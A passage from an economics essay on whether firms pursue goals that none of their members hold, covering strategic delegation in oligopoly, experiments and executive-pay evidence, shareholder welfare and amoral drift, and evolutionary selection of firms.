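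Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied this idea to competition between firms in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and John Vickers and Steven Sklivas published similar models at about the same time. In these models of strategic delegation, each owner wants only profit but can gain by rewarding the manager partly for sales, because the rival's manager then expects the firm to produce more and therefore produces less.

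Suppose that two firms make the same product. Every unit costs 40 to make, and the price is 100 minus the firms' total output. Each owner publishes a contract that tells the manager to maximise

a × profit + (1 − a) × sales,

where sales means revenue and the owner chooses a. The managers then read both contracts and choose their outputs at the same time.

If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, the price is P = 100 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is (P − 40)q₁ and its revenue is Pq₁, so its manager maximises (P − 40a₁)q₁. The manager therefore behaves like a profit-maximiser who believes that a unit costs 40a₁, which equals the true cost of 40 when a₁ = 1 but falls to 28 when a₁ = 0.7.

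For any given q₂, the manager's best output is (100 − 40a₁ − q₂)/2. The same reasoning applies to the other manager, and solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (100 − 80a₁ + 40a₂)/3 and P = (100 + 40a₁ + 40a₂)/3.

Lowering a₁ therefore raises firm 1's output and reduces firm 2's. If both owners reward only profit, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each firm earns 20 × 20 = 400.

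Owner 1 chooses a₁ to maximise actual profit, (P − 40)q₁. Substituting the two expressions above and setting the derivative to zero gives a₁ = 0.875 − 0.25a₂. Owner 2 faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose the same a, where a = 0.875 − 0.25a, which gives a = 0.7. Each firm then makes 24 units, the price falls to 52 and each firm earns 12 × 24 = 288. Both owners are worse off than if they had both paid their managers for profit alone.

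The table shows why neither owner goes back to a = 1 on their own. Each figure is the profit of the owner whose choice is in the left-hand column.

| This owner's choice | Rival has a = 1 | Rival has a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 400 | 256 |
| a = 0.7 | 448 | 288 |

If one owner returned to rewarding only profit (a = 1) while the rival kept a = 0.7, that owner's manager would make only 16 units. The rival's manager would respond to the new contract by making 28, and the price would be 56. The owner who switched would earn 16 × 16 = 256 instead of 288. If both owners agreed to set a = 1, either could gain 48 by breaking the agreement and returning to 0.7. An owner therefore earns more with 0.7 than with 1, whichever of the two values the other chooses.

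Both firms now pursue an objective that is 70 per cent profit and 30 per cent sales. The owners want profit and don't value that mixture for itself. The managers want their pay and would pursue any other mixture for the same salary. Each firm therefore pursues something that none of its members wants for its own sake, even though they are all rational and do their jobs as the contract requires.

### What the result depends on

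The contract works as a commitment only if rivals can see it. Suppose owner 1 secretly changes a₁ from 0.7 to 1 while the other firm still makes 24 units. Manager 1 will cut output to 18, raising the price to 58 and firm 1's profit from 288 to 324. Each owner is therefore tempted to switch secretly to rewarding profit alone, and since each can work out that the other is tempted too, both return to a = 1 and 20 units. Michael Katz argued in 1991 that contracts rivals cannot see have no value as commitments (cited in Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004, *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*). Even publishing the contract may not be enough if the owner can privately promise the manager something different.

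The direction of the result also depends on how the firms compete. When firms choose quantities, one firm's expansion usually makes its rival contract. When they choose prices for similar but not identical products, a price rise by one firm lets the other raise its price too. Each owner then wants the rival to expect high prices, and so discourages sales. Suppose that each firm sells 100 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and that a unit still costs 40. If both managers maximise profit, each firm charges 60 and earns 800. In equilibrium, however, the owners choose a ≈ 1.07, which puts a small penalty on sales. Each firm then charges about 61.8 and earns about 833. Delegation now benefits both owners, while customers pay more. Despite this reversal, the divergence remains, because the managers still pursue something other than profit.

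Owners may drop a manager's sales bonus if the manager can bargain over it. The standard model assumes that the owner makes an offer that the manager can only accept or reject. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let them negotiate the bonus instead. They find that, depending on the managers' bargaining power and how similar the firms' products are, both owners may do best to reward profit alone. A manager with enough power would push the bonus above the level that serves the owner's strategy.

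For the question of firms' goals, the most important objection is that the mixture is only a means. Owners choose a = 0.7 because they want profit, and they will change it when it stops serving that end. Suppose the rival firm closes down. Under the old contract, the remaining manager would make 36 units and sell them at 64, for a profit of 864. Making 30 units and selling them at 70 would earn 900, so the owner would rewrite the contract with a = 1. If instead both firms were still competing and the unit cost rose to 50, the owners would choose a = 0.8. They adapt the contract to pursue profit, just as the managers adapt output to pursue the mixture.

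The goal one observes therefore depends on how long one watches. While the contract lasts, the firm's decisions tend towards the mixture, and anyone who assumed that it was maximising profit would wrongly expect it to make 18 units when its rival makes 24. Over a period in which the owner can rewrite the contract, the overall pattern is profit-seeking, which is the owner's own goal. An individualist can fairly say that the owner's wishes explain the whole arrangement, so strategic delegation is a weaker case than Alder, the imaginary mixer maker, whose directors left its budget rule in place because it kept the peace, not because they wanted higher sales. Even so, the owners do not get the result each would prefer, in which both earn 400, and each one's pursuit of profit helps to prevent it.

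### Experiments with owners and managers

Huck and colleagues tested the theory with 72 students in Berlin. Owners chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a bonus of 12 for each unit sold. This bonus has the same effect as treating a unit's cost as 28 instead of 40, so the predicted outputs match those in the example above. Each manager produces 20 if neither has a bonus and 24 if both do. If only one has a bonus, that manager produces 28 and the other 16. Both managers saw both contracts before choosing an output, and the market ran for 15 "years".

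The owners mostly avoided the bonus. In the two versions where managers chose an output four times a year, owners chose the bonus in 17.8 per cent of cases when the same two firms met every year, and in 16.1 per cent when firms changed rivals each year. In a third version, where firms changed rivals each year and managers chose an output only once a year, owners chose it in 26.7 per cent of cases.

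The owners were probably right to avoid the bonus, because strategic delegation works only if the rival's manager gives way, and these managers often didn't. In theory, a manager without a bonus should produce only 16 units when facing a rival with one, but on average they produced between 20.6 and 23.0. Managers with bonuses also produced less than predicted, between 23.9 and 26.3 units. In the version with fixed rivals, an owner who used the bonus against a profit-only contract earned about 293 points on average, while the theory predicts about 448. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their rivals and accepted lower pay to avoid giving way.

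A later experiment gave the theory more support. In Potters and Yang (2019), *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, 180 people played a more general game in which owners decided how much their managers should care about the rival owner's earnings. A weight of 1 meant a manager cared only about their own owner's earnings, and anything higher made the manager want the rival to do badly. In the game that worked like quantity competition, theory predicted a weight of 1.4. The owners chose 1.38 on average, and they chose a weight above 1 in 73.6 per cent of cases.

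In the game that worked like price competition, the predicted weight was 0.6, which would have made managers friendly to the rival, but owners chose 1.19 on average. Managers in this game cooperated more than the theory predicted, so their owners had little need to make them friendlier. The experiment therefore supports the claim that owners will give managers goals that differ from their own, but not the claim that owners will choose friendly goals when firms compete on price.

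There is less doubt that pay of this kind changes what managers do. *Relative Performance Evaluation and Executive Compensation* (Bönte and Galkin, 2025) reports an online experiment in which participants chose quantities in a market with two firms. Those who earned more for outperforming their rival chose higher quantities than those whose pay depended on their own performance alone. The experimenters set the pay, so the result is evidence about how managers respond to such contracts, but not about whether owners would choose them.

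### What companies pay their executives for

Companies sometimes reward executives for size. In *Strategic incentives for market share*, Ritz (2005) found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all told their shareholders in 2004 that market share helped to determine executives' pay. Merrill Lynch also described its pay programme as a way to maximise shareholder value. General Motors' discounts averaged $7,032 per vehicle in June 2005, compared with $4,022 at Toyota. Ritz argues that market-share incentives can explain the pressure that such discounts put on profits, but calls the evidence selective.

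These companies may not be examples of a goal that no member holds. General Motors' managers themselves had recommended "very aggressive performance targets", and investment bankers have long enjoyed boasting about their market-share rankings. An owner who wants a firm to compete aggressively can hire someone who loves winning instead of writing a special contract. The effect on rivals may be the same, but the firm is pursuing something that at least one of its members wants for its own sake.

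The best evidence for the strategic explanation comes from a change in American disclosure rules, which from 2006 required listed companies to publish much more detail about executive pay. *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield 2018) compares chief executives' contracts before and after the change. If owners use pay to influence rivals, they should add rewards for revenue once rivals can see them. They should do so mainly in large firms, whose conduct matters more to rivals, and in industries where one firm's expansion makes others contract.

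That is roughly what happened. In those industries, about 10 per cent of firms adopted revenue-based pay for the first time in their first year under the new rules. The figure was over 15 per cent among firms with above-median market shares and under 7 per cent among the others. No similar pattern appeared in industries where firms compete more on price. Firms that adopted revenue-based pay spent about 5 per cent more on production. After the rule change, a typical increase in rivals' use of such pay went with a 2.6 per cent fall in a firm's own production costs, which suggests that it was producing less. Before the change, rivals' contracts had no detectable effect. The published version of the study, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield 2021), also reports lower profit margins after the change, as one would expect if aggressive contracts made firms compete harder.

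Firms may also reward revenue because an executive has little control over costs, so paying for profit would expose the executive to pointless risk. It is hard to see why a disclosure rule would make that reason more important, particularly for large firms in only some industries. Bloomfield also found no similar change in the use of earnings or cash flow as performance measures. The study's main weakness is that industries are difficult to classify by how their firms compete, and Potters and Yang point out that pay may itself shape the kind of competition in an industry.

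The effect was also limited. Most large firms did not adopt revenue-based pay in the first year, and about 15 per cent of firms in the relevant industries had used it before the rules changed. Few rivals could have reliably seen those earlier contracts, so the owners of the firms that used them probably had some other reason for rewarding revenue.

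## When shareholders want something other than market value

Models of delegation usually assume that a firm's owners want profit. For a listed company, that means a high market value, which is the total price of its shares. Under certain conditions, all shareholders want managers to maximise market value, even if their tastes and principles differ. When those conditions don't hold, a company may pursue market value even though most of its shareholders would vote against doing so.

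### When all shareholders agree

In *The New Corporate Governance*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2022) describe an ideal economy in which no firm has the market power to influence prices, markets are complete (people can trade every good and insure against every eventuality), and firms pay for any harm they cause. In this economy, a rise in a company's value makes its shareholders richer without affecting anyone else. A shareholder who spends everything on opera and one who gives everything to famine relief will therefore both vote for the policy that makes the company more valuable. They can still agree if the company causes harm it doesn't pay for, provided that they can undo the harm themselves as cheaply as the company could have avoided it.

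When a firm has market power, its shareholders may disagree about prices if some of them are also customers. Suppose a ferry company could add £10,000 to its profit by raising fares. A commuter who owns 1 per cent of the shares would gain £100, but would prefer the old fares if the increase added £300 a year to the cost of commuting. Hart and Zingales know of no case in which shareholders have demanded lower prices for this reason, although workers whose pensions are held in shares have pressed companies to treat employees better.

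When markets are incomplete, a share may offer protection that people can't buy elsewhere. If one company's profits rise whenever the harvest fails, farmers who own its shares may want it to stay in that business even if switching to another would raise its market value. Hart showed in 1979 that this matters little in a large economy, because other investors who want the same protection bid up the share price until it reflects the benefit.

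A more common complication is that most shareholders now own parts of many companies, often through index funds, which hold shares in every company on a published list. Suppose an airline can add £5 million to its profit by cutting fares, which would cost its rival £8 million. Someone who owns 5 per cent of the first airline alone gains £250,000, but someone who owns 5 per cent of both loses £150,000 and so would like the airlines to compete less.

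Azar, Schmalz and Tecu tested whether airlines set fares to benefit shareholders who also own stakes in competing airlines. Hart and Zingales report that this 2018 study found US domestic fares to be 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been if the airlines had had no shareholders in common. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone replied in 2022 that the correlation between common ownership and fares came from differences in the airlines' market shares, not in their ownership. The question remains open, but either way some owners don't get the pricing that would earn them the most. If airlines set fares to benefit shareholders who own several of them, they act against the interests of anyone who owns only one. If each airline sets fares for its own profit, it competes harder than is financially best for its diversified shareholders.

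### Friedman's argument

Harm that a company does not pay for raises a different difficulty, because shareholders may care about it even when they lose no money. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that this is no reason for a company to aim at anything but profit. In his view, an executive is the owners' employee and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the revenue. Owners who care about the cause can give to it themselves. Friedman made the same objection to shareholder campaigns, in which some shareholders try to make others contribute against their will. This argument concerns managers' duties to their employers, unlike his 1953 argument that competition eliminates firms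 that do not maximise profit.

The argument works well for charity, since a pound does as much good from a shareholder as from a company. But Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, object that a company often cannot separate its profits from the damage it does, and that shareholders often cannot undo the damage as cheaply as the company could avoid it. If a food retailer sells chickens raised on antibiotics and so contributes to drug resistance, its shareholders cannot reverse the resistance with their dividends.

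Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) give the example of covid vaccines in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*. Oxfam asked the shareholders of Pfizer and Moderna to support sharing vaccine patents with African countries. The proposals won 27.3 per cent of the votes at Pfizer and 24 per cent at Moderna. Even if the shareholders had instead donated all the extra profit from high prices in Africa to African governments to spend on vaccines, this would have saved fewer lives than selling the vaccines at cost, because high prices reduce the number of doses that people buy.

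### How a takeover can override a unanimous preference

The model in the 2017 paper shows how a company can do something that all its shareholders would vote against. Suppose a company can follow a clean policy and earn £100 million, or a dirty one and earn £110 million while doing £30 million of damage to other people. The dirty policy is worse for society, because its net benefit is £80 million, compared with £100 million for the clean one. Every shareholder gives the damage a weight of 0.5, meaning they would give up 50p to prevent £1 of damage.

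Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible for damage in proportion to their holdings, and only if their own decision causes it. Someone who owns a fraction α of the company therefore compares

α × 100 with α × (110 − 0.5 × 30) = α × 95,

and chooses the clean policy, however large or small α is. Any shareholder whose weight is above (110 − 100)/30, or one third, will do the same. If the damage were only 10, the dirty policy would score 105 and win. That is the case of charity, in which shareholders do better to take the extra profit and give away as much of it as they like, so Friedman's conclusion holds as a special case.

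The calculation treats each voter as pivotal, meaning that their vote decides the outcome. This is very unlikely in a large company, but a vote that isn't pivotal has no effect on the voter's income or on the damage. A low chance of being pivotal therefore shrinks both sides of the comparison by the same proportion.

Now suppose the company has 1,000 shareholders, each with 0.1 per cent of the shares. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at £105 million. If more than half of the shareholders sell, the bidder will force out the rest at a price that values it at £102 million. A shareholder who expects the bid to fail can sell for £105,000 and then buy the same holding back for £100,000. One who expects it to succeed will get £105,000 by selling and £102,000 by holding on. Each shareholder therefore makes more money by selling, whether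 they expect the bid to succeed or fail.

Concern about the damage hardly affects this choice, because a seller gets the better price whether or not the sale is pivotal, but feels responsible for the damage only if it is. Each shareholder's weighted part of the damage is £15,000, but if a single sale has only a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, that part counts for £15. So they all sell, and the bidder adopts the dirty policy and keeps the difference between 105 and 110.

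A board that foresees such a bid has reason to adopt the dirty policy first. As a result, listed companies tend to stop caring about the harm they do, which Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift". They cite Shleifer and Summers's argument that a hostile bidder can profit by breaking earlier managers' unwritten promises to employees.

After a takeover, the company's owner wants exactly what the company does. The divergence is greater when the board adopts the dirty policy to deter a bid and no bid comes. The shareholders would vote for the clean policy, and the directors may prefer it too and adopt the dirty one only to keep their jobs, yet the company pursues market value for as long as the threat lasts. One can still doubt that these shareholders really want a clean company. In the model, they feel no worse about damage they did not decide on, and they will happily pay full price for shares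 in a dirty company. The company's goal differs from theirs only if what they want is defined as what they would choose if the decision were theirs, rather than what leaves them content.

Takeovers like this are now rare in America. Delaware's courts have made it hard to offer a much lower price to shareholders who hold out, and boards can use "poison pills", which in effect force a hostile bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales think that some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise market value. The belief has some basis, since a Delaware court ruled in 2010 that the directors of craigslist, a classified advertising site, had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. Some evidence is also consistent with drift. Shive and Forster found in 2020 that privately held companies curb pollution more than listed ones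 do, though owners who care about pollution may be more likely to keep their companies private.

### Why the drift rarely runs the other way

A wealthy environmentalist who bought the dirty company and cleaned it up would lose 10, because the shareholders will not sell for less than 110 and the clean company would be worth only 100. Other people would get most of the benefit, so everyone who cares about the damage would rather someone else bought the company. In the model, people also have no moral reason to step in, because they don't feel responsible for harm that they merely fail to prevent.

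Hart and Zingales support this last assumption with two experiments. In one, half of the participants preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share some money. In the other, between 10 and 25 per cent of households did not answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might visit. These results show that many people avoid moral decisions, but they are weaker evidence that people feel nothing about harm that someone else has caused.

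The asymmetry depends partly on the shareholders' moral views, but amoral drift largely persists even if they are consequentialists. A consequentialist judges actions only by their results, and so would feel as guilty about allowing damage as about causing it. In Hart and Zingales's version, this guilt is still proportional to the shareholding, so someone who owns a fraction α of the dirty company will bid for the rest only if 10 is less than α × 15. That requires a stake of more than two thirds, and someone with such a stake could usually change the policy without a bid. Consequentialists would also sell a clean company to a dirty bidder, because their own sale is so unlikely to affect the outcome.

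The bid fails if shareholders follow Kant's rule of acting only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. A Kantian shareholder imagines all the shareholders selling and compares the gain of 5 from the bidder's offer with the full weighted damage of 15. Even an offer of 110 would be too low, because the gain would be only 10. But Hart and Zingales point out that people who reasoned this way would also never shirk at work or sell an overpriced car, and most of economics would no longer apply to them.

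### Vague aims, mission guardians and governments

Managers who are allowed to pursue goals other than market value may use those goals as an excuse. Friedman thought that talk of social responsibility often disguised actions taken for other reasons. A manager who misses a profit target could claim to have been protecting the environment, and this would be hard to disprove. Hart and Zingales accept that this worry is legitimate, and would have shareholders vote on specific questions, such as whether Walmart should sell high-capacity gun magazines. They add that managers can use profit as an excuse too. After the drug company Turing raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold, its chief executive, Martin Shkreli, said that the law required him to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he could have left the price alone without fear of being sued.

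Founders who don't trust future shareholders can try to keep control from them, for example with shares that carry extra votes or a board that chooses its own successors. A 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary investors but not from employees and suppliers. Both companies gave these groups large stakes in future profits and could not easily replace them. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman returned within days. *Amoral Drift* describes its explanation as partly speculative, and employees may have had reasons other than money for supporting Altman.

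Guardians who are safe from such pressure may also do badly. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find only one earlier company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, in which self-appointed guardians could override investors for the sake of a mission. They think the guardians of Ben & Jerry's, a former Unilever subsidiary, harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they intended.

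Friedman's followers would prefer to let governments deal with the harm companies do. If a tax made companies pay for all the damage they did, shareholders would again agree on maximising what was left after the tax. Hart and Zingales doubt that politics works so well. A regulation requiring companies to treat their workers with dignity would be hard to write, for example, and addressing climate change requires many governments to act together.

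Voters may respond to what companies do. Döttling, Levit and colleagues (2024), in *Voting on Public Goods*, model an economy in which citizens first vote on a subsidy for a public good such as clean air, and companies then decide how much of it to provide. If shareholders push companies to provide more than the typical citizen wants, citizens vote for a smaller subsidy. When subsidies work perfectly, the two effects cancel out and shareholders' votes make no difference. Real subsidies also reward some useless activities, so companies that act voluntarily can reduce waste. But people with more shares get more votes, so the result moves towards what wealthy people want, and a citizen benefits only if the typical shareholder wants something similar.

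### The case for letting shareholders vote

In their later paper, Hart and Zingales strengthen the case for voting by dropping the assumption that concern shrinks with the size of a holding. Suppose a retailer could prevent harm worth 180 by no longer selling chickens raised on antibiotics, at a cost of 120. With three equal shareholders, each would lose 40, and everyone else combined would gain 100, which is the 180 benefit minus the other two shareholders' loss of 80. A shareholder will vote to stop the sales if they give other people's welfare a weight above 0.4. With 100 equal shareholders, each would lose only 1.2 and everyone else would gain 61.2, so a weight of about 0.02 is enough.

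Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) generalize this result in *Exit versus Voice*. Voting achieves what is best for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible. Selling shares in protest or boycotting the company's products does so only if everyone is significantly socially responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, selling and boycotting work better than voting, but they generally don't achieve the best outcome either.

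The new assumption also weakens the argument about takeovers. In the example with 1,000 shareholders, the dirty policy costs other people about £20 million on balance. A shareholder who gives this harm a weight of 0.5, and has a one in a thousand chance of being pivotal, will count it as £10,000. That is more than the £3,000 or £5,000 gain from selling, so the shareholder will refuse to sell. The company will still change hands if shareholders all expect nearly everyone else to sell, because each one's chance of being pivotal is then almost zero.

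In practice, fund managers cast many of the votes. Hart and colleagues estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together typically hold about 22 per cent of a large American company and cast about 29 per cent of the votes. All three say they seek long-term value, but they vote differently. Of a hundred environmental and social proposals at large companies between 2021 and 2023, Vanguard opposed 72 per cent, BlackRock 45 per cent and State Street 28 per cent. Hart and colleagues see this as a sign that the managers' own values affect their votes, though the managers could also disagree about what is profitable.

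The funds have begun to let investors choose a voting policy for their shares. When Vanguard offered this to small investors, only 2 per cent made a choice, and 40 per cent of those handed the decision back to Vanguard. Someone with shares in 500 companies and almost no chance of changing the result of a vote has little reason to study the questions. Hart and colleagues therefore propose that each fund choose an assembly of its investors by lot, pay them for their time and give them access to experts. The assembly would decide, or recommend, how the fund should vote on environmental, social and political issues.

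Some critics doubt that votes represent shareholders even when shareholders take part. Levit, Malenko and Maug's model in *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (2024) shows that easier trading before a vote can give more weight to shareholders with extreme views, and that shareholders can sometimes do better by leaving the decision to the board. Döttling and colleagues warn that letting a fund's small investors vote separately may break up the block of votes that gives them joint influence. The law article *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) argues that funds and other intermediaries vote in bulk, paying little attention to the particular company, because regulators generally require them to vote although they gain little from doing it well.

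Mejia and Bonaldi (2025), in *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, criticise the proposal's ethical assumptions. People whom a company harms have no vote unless they own shares, so even a perfect vote would protect them only as far as shareholders cared about them.

### What recent votes reveal

Votes on shareholder proposals are not a good guide to what people who invest through funds want, since most funds believe they must vote for whatever maximises value. In 2021, 81 per cent of votes at DuPont supported a proposal to disclose how much plastic the company released, and 64 per cent at ExxonMobil supported one about its lobbying on climate. This support suggests that shareholders want more than money, but disclosure costs little and may even help investors to value a company. The vaccine proposals, which would have cost Pfizer and Moderna some profit, won only about a quarter of the votes.

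*Individual Investor Ideology* (Jackson and Zytnick, 2025) gives more direct evidence, from the votes of individual American shareholders between 2015 and 2017. Average support was 29.8 per cent for environmental and social proposals and 90 per cent for proposals from management. A shareholder tended to vote much the same way whatever the subject, and someone who supported an environmental or social proposal was almost as likely to support an unrelated one about how a company was run. A single factor, apparently attitude to management, explained 56 per cent of the variation in votes.

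Political views mattered too. In places where the Republican share of the vote was 10 percentage points higher, individual shareholders' support for environmental and social proposals was 13.2 points lower. Recent share prices also predicted votes, even on questions where they had little relevance. A vote on pollution may therefore reflect anger with the managers or loyalty to a party more than a considered view of how much the damage matters. Jackson and Zytnick still think managers could use votes to learn roughly what shareholders want on many subjects, because shareholders' views are so consistent.

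Their figures suggest that most individual shareholders were not demanding a cleaner company and failing to get it. But the figures don't show how many would give up profit to prevent a particular harm, because someone who cares about pollution may still think a proposal is badly designed. In surveys, many people have wanted companies to boycott Russia despite the cost, and Hart and colleagues cite other studies in which people kept their social preferences when these cost them real money. The model, in which every shareholder has the same weight of 0.5, is therefore best understood as showing that a company's goals can differ from those of all its owners, and not as a description of the typical company.

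## Goals produced by competition and survival

If competition forces firms that lose money to close, those that remain may behave as if they sought profit, even if nobody in them does. Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) explains how this could happen.

### Alchian's argument

Alchian started from uncertainty. A manager choosing between two investments faces a range of possible results from each, and the one with the higher average may also carry the greater risk of ruin. Nobody can tell beforehand which will earn more, so nobody can follow the instruction "maximise profit". But some firms make money and others lose it, and those that keep losing it disappear. A firm needs a positive profit to survive, not the highest possible one, and may earn it by luck.

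In Alchian's main example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the petrol is then moved to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again, and the traffic shifts although no traveller has changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing the travellers' plans.

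A firm's long survival does not prove foresight either. Alchian cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would be playing after a thousand. A few century-old companies are therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many companies started.

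Alchian thought that real managers imitate successful firms rather than act at random. They copy whatever those firms have in common, such as a customary mark-up or advertising policy, because they have no better guide. Some copy badly and improve on the original by accident, and others then copy the improvement. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

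### Friedman's "as if"

In 1953 Milton Friedman appealed to competition to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He thought economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. The leaves on a tree lie roughly as if each had sought the most sunlight it could get, and an expert billiard player plays as if he had calculated the angles. Friedman argued that firms similarly act as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and sought the highest expected returns. He reasoned that businesses whose habits happen to come close to this will prosper and expand, while the others will lose resources.

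Economists often credit Alchian with this conclusion, as Kim and Kwon do in *Strategic delegation and second mover advantage in duopoly* (2017). *One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim Alchian's 1950 paper for their side. But Alchian's claim is weaker than Friedman's, which is that surviving firms come close to the best that any firm could do. In Alchian's account, firms only have to do better than their actual rivals to survive, so if every firm is badly run, some badly run firms will survive.

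Friedman's comparisons of a firm to a billiard player and to a leaf also differ from each other. The player wants to win and will change the shot if someone moves the ball, whereas a leaf stays where it grew. If a new wall shades one side of the tree, the leaves there thin out and others grow elsewhere. "As if" covers both cases, so a firm could fit Friedman's theory perfectly whether it is like the player or the leaf.

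### Does the firm change, or only the population?

Suppose two towns each have 100 laundries. In both towns, half the laundries employ four people per machine and half employ two, so the average is three. Then wages rise. In the first town, 20 of the laundries with four people per machine change to two. In the second town, no laundry changes its staffing, but 30 of those with four people per machine go out of business. The average falls to about 2.6 in both towns.

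The averages therefore can't show whether any laundry was trying to keep its costs down, so one has to follow individual laundries. In the first town, 20 laundries responded to the change in a way that protected their profits, which is some evidence that profit is their effective goal. In the second town, the average fell only because some laundries closed. If wages fell again, the first town's laundries could rehire, but in the second town somebody would have to open a new laundry of the old kind.

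Alchian makes the same point about wages. Every employer might truthfully tell a researcher that higher wages didn't affect how many people the firm employed, and the average ratio of labour to capital could still fall. The theory predicts that the set of firms will change, even if no individual firm does.

Imitation makes the test harder to apply. A laundry that copies its most successful neighbour changes its behaviour in response to the neighbour, not to its own profit. If the neighbour's method stops being profitable, the copier will keep using it until the neighbour visibly suffers. The copier may therefore look like a profit-seeker over ten years, but like a firm that only wants to resemble its neighbour over one.

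Some changes happen too quickly for selection to explain, and come from firms themselves changing. For example, Bloomfield found that revenue-based pay spread within a year of the American disclosure rules.

### What selection needs in order to work

Selection can favour a way of doing business only if firms stick to it. If laundries chose their staffing afresh each year by tossing a coin, a laundry's success one year would not help predict its success the next, and the closure of unsuccessful laundries would have no lasting effect on how the rest were staffed. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that firms have routines that are stable enough for selection to act on. Routines are regular ways of doing things, such as setting a price, ordering stock or deciding how much to spend on research. They can outlast the people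 who carry them out, and firms mostly keep them until results become bad enough to prompt a search for something better.

For profitable ways of doing business to spread, profitable firms must also grow faster than others. Two firms might start with equal capital, one earning 10 per cent a year on it and the other 4 per cent. If both reinvest everything, the first will own about 75 per cent of their combined capital after twenty years. If the first firm's owners instead spend most of its profit, so that its capital grows by only 3 per cent a year, its share will fall to about 45 per cent, and the less profitable way of doing business will be more common.

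Finally, there must be enough competition. The only ferry company on a route can waste a lot of money every year and still make a profit. With only a few competitors, selection can even work against firms that seek profit. In the earlier example of two firms with published pay contracts, a firm that rewarded its manager partly for sales earned more than a rival that rewarded only profit. If one of them had to close, it would probably be the one trying to maximise profit. Kim and Kwon show that this depends on timing. If one firm settles both its contract and its output before the other moves, both owners do best to reward profit alone.

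### Why profit maximisers may die out

In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) reached the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate at random, it fails if it runs out of capital, and each addition to its capital brings a smaller return than the last. They define profit as a firm's expected total payouts, with later payouts discounted. Money kept in the firm counts only if it leads to later payouts.

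Each pound that a firm keeps gives it some protection against a run of losses, but the owners have to wait for that pound. The protection is worth less as the reserve grows, so a profit-maximising firm builds its reserve up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Since the reserve never exceeds that level, the firm is certain to fail eventually, when a long enough run of losses wipes the reserve out. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can let its reserve grow without limit, and so has some chance of surviving forever.

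Suppose a firm starts with £4 million and earns an average of £1 million a year, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and its owners discount future payouts at 5 per cent a year. To maximise profit, it should pay out nothing until it has about £8.4 million, and then everything above that. Another firm, identical in other respects, pays out a steady £500,000 a year. In the model, its chance of never failing is

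1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s),

where m is its average earnings, w its payout, y its starting capital and s the variance of its earnings. Here that is 1 − exp(−2 × 0.5 × 4/4), or about 63 per cent. The table shows how many firms of each kind would be left if many of both started at the same time.

| Years after the start | Profit maximisers left | Steady payers left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78% | 67% |
| 100 | 40% | 63% |
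| 300 | 7% | 63% |

Dutta and Radner's result is about the very long run, and few industries stay the same for that long. In this example, the profit maximisers are ahead for more than forty years because they pay out nothing while they are poor, and they last about 110 years on average.

The steady payer also has to attract investors. At the start, its expected payouts are worth about £7.3 million to them, which is less than the profit maximiser's £14.9 million but well above the £4 million invested. It can therefore raise money unless investors can easily do better elsewhere. Dutta and Radner show that some firms can attract investors without maximising profit if potential firms differ enough in productivity. If anybody could copy the most productive firm instantly, only profit maximisers would get money, but even a short delay in copying makes it possible for others to raise some. Even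 when new firms keep arriving, the firms that survive forever accumulate, and the share of profit maximisers shrinks towards zero.

Dutta and Radner leave out takeovers, which might remove managers who hoard cash. They also count firms rather than the wealth those firms hold. In a related model by Dutta and Sundaram, which they cite, firms that aim at survival become the great majority, but the few remaining profit maximisers come to hold most of the wealth. Much also depends on what "profit" means. If it meant total earnings, as it does for Nelson and Winter, a firm could maximise it by never paying its owners anything. That would also give the firm its best chance of survival, but its owners would be unlikely to consider it a success.

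Selection may favour firms that keep money their owners would rather have. This conflicts with the owners' goals, though perhaps not with those of the managers, who have jobs to protect. But these firms do not necessarily aim to survive. A firm that pays out £500,000 every year out of habit, in good times and bad, may last for centuries without adjusting anything in order to survive.

### Do firms actually maximise profit?

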